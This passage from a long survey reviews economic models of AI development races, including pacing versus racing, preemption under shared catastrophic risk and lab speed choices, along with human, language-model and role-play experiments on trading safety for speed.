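In the repeated RAND game, restraint can last if each side notices quickly when the other speeds up. But the countries in that game have only two speeds, and time spent at the slower one doesn't make the next system safer. In a real pause, safety research would continue while capabilities stood still. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They released the paper in September 2026, the same month Dario Amodei called for slower capability development so that safety work could catch up. They ask whether firms that care only about profit would pause in this way without a government forcing them to.

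### A race against a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, the fastest possible. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so ten periods at full speed add ten units. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises by *g* units a period, where *g* is between 0 and 1. When firms race at full speed, their capability therefore grows faster than the threshold, and neither firm can speed up the threshold's rise.

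There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or rises as the distance grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the firms pause above the threshold, existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them. A firm that pauses can start again at any time, whereas in *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, stopping is final.

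Until a disaster, a firm's profit is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), with α larger than β. So when both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both then advance at speed *g*, they stay on the threshold, run no risk and see their profits grow at *g*(α − β). With a discount rate of *r*, the value of this to each firm, as a multiple of its current profit, is

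1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, but the hazard can rise as the frontier pulls away. Fudenberg and Koh sum up this changing hazard in an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much. The value of racing is then

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which gives

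λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, it is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 per period. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as well as joint racing if the race has an effective hazard of at least 2 percent per period.

Passing this cutoff makes pacing possible, but racing also remains possible unless the effective hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. With α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and *r* = 0.05, the higher cutoff is 0.05, and the model has the following outcomes.

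| Effective hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.3 | 50.0 | Racing only |
| 0.02 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.03 | 33.3 | 25.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 33.3 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.01, the firms cannot sustain any understanding. A firm that races can never fall behind, so it faces the same danger as if both raced and earns at least as much. Either firm can secure a value of 50 by racing, so neither will accept 33.3.

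### Why a race can continue when both firms would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.03, both firms prefer pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than it would if both slowed down.

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, sits on the threshold, and expects its rival to race regardless. If it slows to the speed of safety for a short time *t* and then races again, it avoids a cumulative hazard of λ*t* but ends up with (1 − *g*)*t* less capability, which lowers its later profits by a fraction of about α(1 − *g*)*t*. Slowing down is therefore worth it only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α, which is the higher cutoff. If both firms slow down, each loses less profit because its rival is also less capable, so the loss depends on α − β instead of α.

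In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard lies between the two cutoffs. A firm with a small lead waits for its rival to catch up, but the rival keeps racing, so the firm starts racing again. Waiting first is worth 0.3396 times the firm's current profit flow, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448 times that flow. A firm exactly level with a determined racer is in an even worse position, because the rival sets the frontier and the danger is the same whatever the firm does.

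Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. A believable promise or a shared rule could therefore end the race without changing anyone's profits.

Pacing also has to start early enough. A pause that begins when the frontier is already far above the threshold means a long wait with little growth and continuing danger. With a constant hazard of 0.03 anywhere above the threshold and the other numbers from the table unchanged, two level firms do better by pausing than by racing only if safety can catch up within about 6.4 periods. If one firm is ahead, the pacing strategy requires it to give up its lead by waiting while its rival races to draw level.

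More patient firms are easier to hold to pacing when the hazard rises during the race, because the worst danger comes late. Faster safety progress also helps, because keeping to the threshold then means giving up less growth. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the example's two cutoffs from 0.02 to 0.004 and from 0.05 to 0.01.

Safety work that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold can raise the chance of a disaster by leading firms to race. Suppose it lowers the hazard from 0.022 to 0.018 per period. The firms could have paced themselves at the higher hazard and run no risk, but at the lower one they race, and the chance of a disaster within fifty periods is about 59 percent.

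In these results, the firms look only at the current state of the race. Fudenberg and Koh also let them remember the past and make threats. The firms can then agree to pace, under the threat that both will race forever if either breaks the agreement. If the hazard never rises above the higher cutoff, the agreement works under exactly the same condition as before, which is that pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But cooperation between firms is not always safe for everyone else. For some values, their model also has an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

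### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capabilities immediately. But AI companies build and use systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. In this version, only deployed systems earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival.

A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can now race for *L* periods before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) units. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. The longer the rival takes to find out, the larger this lead and the stronger the temptation to cheat.

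With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.03, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 11.8 periods. At a hazard of 0.022, just above the lower cutoff, the longest lag it can survive is about 2.2 periods. Pacing can survive any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the higher cutoff, and it cannot survive at all if the effective hazard is below the lower one. Racing remains possible at every lag.

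Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Firms could do this by admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who follow a company's unreleased work. The paper's example is METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In the Armstrong model, knowing a rival's capability could make a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that knowledge lets a firm respond when a rival accelerates, and the prospect of a response discourages the rival from accelerating.

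The model makes pacing look easier than it would be, because both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and run no risk while they stay on it. Real developers disagree about how much safety work is enough, so a company that honestly places the threshold higher than its rival does may appear to be cheating and set off the race both wanted to avoid.

### A shared loss that cancels out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk restrains rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two states decide whether to deploy an AGI that is worth *V* to whichever of them deploys first and nothing to the other. It is aligned with probability *p*. If it isn't, both states lose *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*. The payoffs are

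leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, is in both lines and cancels, so leading is better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

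Suppose *p* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500. The suicide region then covers prizes from 12.5 to 137.5. At a prize of 50, a state expects −70 from leading and −100 from following, so it deploys, even though both states would be better off with the zero they would get if neither did. Doubling *D* to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes at which states deploy against their own interests.

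The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, because its ability to retaliate keeps its enemy from attacking. The state then suffers a nuclear war only if it strikes first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, a state that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival deploys a misaligned system.

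A warning shot is a smaller disaster that might frighten developers into cooperating. By the same reasoning, it would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance through new liability rules. It could convince both states that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* does not affect which of them deploys first.

States might also learn from a disaster that their systems are less likely to be aligned, and *p* does not cancel. If they lowered their estimate of *p* from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize at which they deploy would rise from 12.5 to 25. They would still deploy for a prize of 50, but the example shows that the probability of failure and the size of the disaster affect the decision differently.

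Fear of a careless rival gives a state another reason to deploy first, and that reason grows stronger the more the state fears catastrophe. If it believes its own system would be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it expects leading to also reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. With *D* at 500, this reduction is worth 50, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy an AGI of no economic value just to keep its rival from going first.

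The paper proposes two ways to close the suicide region. A regulator could require any developer to post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacked independent safety certification. To match the full harm to both states, the sum would have to be 2*D*. Nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, according to the paper, though a smaller sum would still help. The leader could also promise the follower part of the prize. In the example above, the follower would need about 48 percent.

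Verification alone would help only for a time. A state that knows its rival is years from AGI can wait, but once it learns that the rival is close, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper therefore proposes combining verification with a shared prize.

### Why the models disagree about high risk

As in the RAND game, a shared loss cancels out of a state's decision only if the state expects the danger to exist whatever it does. That expectation is built into the suicide-region model, where the follower's rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same level of safety.

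Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q* if the state holds back, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. With the winner taking everything, leading is now better only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*

At *q* = 1, this threshold is the lower limit of the suicide region and doesn't depend on *D*. At *q* = 0, it is the upper limit, and a state deploys only if it expects to gain. In the example with *D* = 500, setting *q* to 0.5 means a state deploys when the prize exceeds 75. Doubling *D* raises the threshold to 137.5. The size of the catastrophe deters a state to the extent that the state's restraint makes its rival less likely to deploy.

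The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can produce that effect. A firm that sees its rival pause has a reason to pause too, since a disaster would end its own profits, and the threshold catches up while both wait. When a firm is level with a rival that will race regardless, slowing down changes nothing, so the firm races, as in the suicide-region model. The two papers disagree about how common such rivals are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the other side's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race is already under way.

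The two models also differ in their payoffs for winning. The suicide-region game ends when one side deploys, and the follower gets nothing, so a state that hesitates even briefly can lose everything. This suits states that believe the first AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which suits companies that sell successive generations of a product, a firm that falls a little behind earns a little less and can still catch up. Someone who expects the first AGI to bring a decisive advantage should therefore expect danger to restrain the race less.

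### Waiting in order to learn

A state may also delay because it will understand the technology better later. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of each period. At level 3, a state can deploy without any risk of disaster. At lower levels, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, and at level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, its enmity, which is always less than 1.

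In one worked example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is at level 2 while the other is at level 1. If each deployment of the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state holds back. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the lagging state holds back. Above about 20 percent, the leading state can hold back too, and if the lagging state catches up, both use only the weaker version.

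High risk does restrain rivals in this model, because if they wait, they may learn how to deploy the technology safely. The race is least likely to end in disaster when the technology is either very safe or very dangerous. In between, a modest improvement in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging states to deploy technology they would otherwise have held back, though a large enough improvement still lowers it.

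These figures describe the best case, because the paper, a preliminary draft from 2022, reports the least dangerous equilibrium wherever there are several. In its calculations, the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. Each state then refrains only if it expects the other to, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Laggards that are far behind or only moderately hostile usually wait, but one that is close to the leader and sees defeat as nearly as bad as disaster has little to lose by gambling on an unsafe version. The danger then falls if that laggard catches up. In the Armstrong model with public information, by contrast, close races are the most dangerous. The comparison suggests that keeping a capable, hostile rival slightly behind is not always safer than letting it catch up.

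A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. The pact can enforce itself because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when being ahead brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is in a middle range. Sharing discoveries therefore helps in some races, though a narrower gap can be dangerous in others.

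### How much danger the race adds

These models show when rivals might hold back, but not how much difference that would make. Gan (2026) tries to estimate the difference in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. To do so, he assumes that rivals cannot react as the race goes on. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

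In the model, racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and complete the transition in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same share for every lab to maximize their combined payoff, the transition takes 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 5.8 percent.

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. The 75 percent is a scenario input rather than his own estimate, and he treats it as the upper end of a range. The benefit of delay also depends on that example, because Gan set the rate of safety learning so that a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gives that figure for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and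 the government caps it. At that rate of learning, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only expose them to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

The common rule is also close to a halt, because it cuts the research share to 0.06 percent. Progress continues mainly because computing power doubles every six months. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the transition by at most twelve months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is still 47 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a delay of more than four years, which would be much harder to arrange than a short pause.

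Even so, the labs would gain from the rule. Gan counts only their own financial stakes, not anyone else's losses. By his formula, after allowing for survival and delay, each lab's expected payoff under the common rule is more than three times its expected payoff from racing.

### The contest and the hazard externality

Two forces lead labs to race in this model despite that loss. One is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a prize. The other is the hazard externality, which here covers only the losses to rival labs.

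A lab that arrives a month earlier gains about 0.25 percent from receiving its payoff sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75 percent in all. But it counts only a third of the loss that its speed causes the three labs, so it keeps speeding up until each month saved adds three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, to the cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, the labs arrive together, so speed doesn't change anyone's odds, and they count the whole loss. They accept another month of delay if it removes as little as 0.25 percent from the cumulative hazard.

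Gan removes each force separately to see what remains.

| Case | Hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay | Research share | Length of transition | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

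Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the loss acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the benefit of better odds of winning.

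If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when this is done first and 20 percent when it is done second, an average of 44 percent. By that average, the hazard externality becomes more important than the contest. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, so racing still accounts for most of the danger, but it adds about 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the full-speed risk is 75 percent.

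The contest's large share results partly from Gan's method. He assumed that racing labs use 50 percent of their computing power for research, then set the contest's strength to produce that figure. Under his assumptions, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain such a fast race, but the model does not measure how strongly real companies respond to the prize. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no contest strength reproduces the 50 percent figure, because the other forces already push the labs above it.

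In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of labs. If a head start affects the contest equally in both cases, two labs have a research share of 11 percent and face a 53 percent risk, while four labs reach the maximum share of 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding on fragmentation, although Gan gives each new lab its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed amount.

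### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule for all three labs. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three make the same cut.

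When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's baseline lies exactly on this boundary, so a small slowdown there has no effect on the rivals, and only a large one makes them slow down.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. He finds that the accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. A voluntary promise to go slower would also fail, since every lab would gain by breaking it.

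The Accord could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the labs would also take computing power from customers to raise their research share to 75 percent, the most they could then spare. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would be 63 percent at the old speed, but the labs would race faster and raise it to 66 percent. Apart from a common rule, only the immediate publication of all capability findings slows the labs in Gan's model.

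Gan's verdict on the Accord follows from his assumption that labs choose a fixed speed and cannot respond to what an auditor reports about a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can respond, and an auditor who revealed a lab's unreleased capabilities to its rivals might make pacing possible where secrecy had prevented it. The Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so for now it offers little of that benefit.

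## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The models so far describe what developers would do if they worked out their best choice and made it. Experiments can show whether people facing similar incentives give up safety for speed. The most direct experiments use a game based on a theoretical model by The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors.

### The evolutionary model behind the game

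*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers need *W* rounds of safe work to reach a prize *B*. A developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Each round also brings in income, and the faster developer gets more of it.

Players in this model do not calculate their best choice. They belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing better. A player copies another's strategy with probability

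1/(1 + exp(−β × *d*))

where *d* is how much more the other player earns and β is the strength of selection. When β is close to zero, players copy almost at random. The population starts with three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

Suppose the race is short, so that the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers each expect *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and expect *sB*/(2*W*), which they keep with probability 1 − *p*. The pair therefore does better by being safe when

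*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Averaged over a safe and an unsafe rival, unsafe work earns 3*s*(1 − *p*) times as much as safe work, so safety tends to spread only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

At *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, the population shifts to unsafe work even though every member would earn more if all were safe. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat the rest and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

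When the risk is below 33 percent, Han and colleagues find that unsafe work gives the highest social welfare and that regulating it could do harm. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also try a version in which a disaster destroys the safe rival's earnings, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same because a developer that has lost a short race has almost no earnings to lose. The model leaves out people outside the race, so a government cannot use it to judge when speed is good for the public.

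Long races put less pressure on developers to neglect safety because the income from each round outweighs the distant prize. With the model's standard costs and no chance of detection, conditional safety tends to beat unsafe work once the risk exceeds 25 percent, although developers would earn more from unsafe work at any risk up to 50 percent. Between those two levels, developers tend to be more careful than their profits justify.

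### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game, and the results supported neither of their main preregistered hypotheses. People chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk of a setback was 60 percent or 90 percent, although the researchers had expected safer play at the higher risk. They had also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

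The participants came from an online recruitment platform and played in pairs, each running a company in a technological race. In every round both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

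Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. But at the end of the race, the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race, while a loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

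The formulas in the study give the following expected earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, players who must pick one option for the whole race face a coordination game like the stag hunt.

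Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent condition after seeing their first results. People in that condition chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than in the other two. But that comparison treats the two members of a pair as independent, and the risk level has no significant effect in regressions that account for the pairing. The groups also differed in their share of South Africans, who made up 69 percent of the players at 10 percent risk, 23 percent at 60 percent and 43 percent at 90 percent. So it is unclear how much even a large change in private risk affected people's choices.

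### How rivals and race position affected choices

The study's positive findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round (coefficient about 0.61, *p* = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

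The estimate depends on the statistical model. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline, and in that regression the coefficient is 0.28 and not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to a rival may therefore be a lasting difference in recklessness between pairs.

The evidence that people take risks because they have fallen behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being ahead reduced Unsafe play in one specification (−0.296, *p* = 0.048) but not significantly in another that left out the player's first choice (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to more Unsafe play.

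Over a whole race, winners also played Unsafe more often on average than losers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, reports a gap of 16 percentage points. This is probably because Unsafe moves a company faster, so people who choose it more often tend to win. A player who is behind may still be tempted to take a risk in the next round.

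Earlier laboratory contests give some support to the idea that people's standing affects how much risk they take. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when it improved their relative result, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the reward. The last finding fits the models in which a larger gap between first and second place makes racing more attractive. But the effects varied with the rules, gender and whether people had won before. Few of the contests ran for many rounds with risk building up as players went faster, though Zizzo ran a repeated patent race in 2002.

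### The missing comparison

The human experiment had no condition without competition, so it cannot show that competition made anybody less safe. The unsafe choice paid more in every round, and people with no rival might have chosen it just as often. The exploratory results describe how people behave once they are in a race. The researchers caution against reading these results as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

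Each player's risk also affected only that player, and only if they won or tied. Players could avoid the setback by falling behind, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would also harm the company that came second. We cannot tell from this game whether a shared danger would make people more careful. They might hold back for the sake of others, or consider only their own share of the loss, as the labs in Gan's model do.

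Still, the weak response to risk fits poorly with theories in which a large enough danger restrains rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of their game with a fourth strategy, which starts Unsafe and then copies the rival. Pham and colleagues report that, with strong selection, the model predicts Unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. People's rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model comes closest to these with weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy. The participants were playing for a few pounds, though, and people might think harder about a 90 percent risk of losing something vital to them.

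### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, reported on seven language models playing the same game. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. Each model played against copies of itself.

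Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People were in the middle, at 56 percent. The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people, from the second round on, and for the five models with published rates at each level of maximum risk.

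| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

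People's play varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every game into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 games fell into just two. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the human games came from 340 people and each model's games came from a single system.

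Only the two OpenAI models played the published races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. These races are a poor test of the prediction that more developers make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies.

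The wording of the instructions had a far larger effect. Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive in six steps, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

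The models may also not have understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers retold the same game through different stories, its share of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third. These results do not show how well the other seven models understood the race, but they are a reason not to treat a model's choices as reasoned strategy.

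If companies or governments ask AI systems how fast to go, the answer could depend on which model they use and how they describe themselves. An executive who tells a model that the company is bold may get a bold recommendation just because of that description. Rivals who consult the same model could also all get advice that leans the same way, towards caution or speed. These are inferences from a simple game in which the models made moves and did not advise anyone, and Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

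### Role-play exercises

Experiments in which players choose between two buttons leave out most of what companies and governments can do in a race. Players have many more options in Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise that began in 2018. They form four teams, two representing states (usually the United States and China) and two representing technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose policy actions, which they may keep secret. They can negotiate, spy on one another, sign treaties and go to war. A facilitator decides the results.

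*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators saw races between companies in most games. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often gave it low priority in their own research. Deception was also common. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret.

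When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Gan's model gives the opposite result because immediate publication removes much of the reward for being ahead. In the games, a published breakthrough could let several teams build the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each system then needed its own dice roll for safety, and a single failure was enough to make the game end badly.

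Races between states often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end usually failed. Outcomes were best when teams recognized the danger early, spent a long time building trust, and agreed to a treaty with strict verification. This broadly agrees with the models in which rivals hold back only if they can see what the others are doing.

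This is weaker evidence than the human experiment, despite its realism. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper with one colleague. They set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so a race in the game is little evidence that one would happen without those rules. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

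The players were not typical either. Groups found the game by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI strategy or risk. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many effective altruists worry about AI. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Their background makes their moves better informed, but they may also have acted out a story about AI races they already knew. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases.

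### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would randomly assign people to race or not to race and keep everything else the same. It could reuse the steps and stopping rule of the human experiment, with a fixed income of 1 unit a round for Safe and 2 for Unsafe. Some people would work alone and receive a prize of 50 units regardless of speed. Others would work in pairs and see each other's progress, but each would still receive 50 units. In the remaining pairs, whoever was further ahead would receive 100 units. Everyone would face a setback on the same terms, whether they won or lost.

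The contest for the prize would explain any difference between the two kinds of pair, and having another company to watch would explain any difference between the first two groups. With a guaranteed prize and a maximum risk of 60 percent, someone who always chose Safe would expect 59 units, while someone who always chose Unsafe would expect about 27. If people chose Safe when the prize was guaranteed but Unsafe when they had to compete for it, competition would be the likely reason.

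The experiment should also vary who loses money after a setback. In half the groups, only the player who caused the setback would lose money. In the other half, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings and cancel a donation to charity, which would represent losses to people outside the race. The main outcome should be how often setbacks occur, since a small rise in Unsafe play matters more when a single setback harms everyone.

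Such a study would not need to be large. In the human experiment, the share of Unsafe choices varied between people with a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 90 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in that share, or up to twice as many if partners behave very similarly. The existing conditions had between 97 and 136 people each.

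Another version could let players spend rounds on research that lowers the risk of a setback for everyone. This would test the argument for pacing and whether a race keeps people from doing that research. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with government officials and AI company staff, who may respond to a rival differently from online volunteers.

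## What earlier races in science and armaments show

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, nearly provides the comparison that the laboratory game lacked. Most researchers in the field compete to publish a structure first, but some publicly funded groups have much less reason to. Hill and Stein (2025) used this difference in *Race to the Bottom* to estimate how much competition lowers the quality of the work.

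### How Hill and Stein measured competition and quality

To solve a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography, a team grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the data. It then deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A team can improve its structure by spending longer growing the crystals and refining the model.

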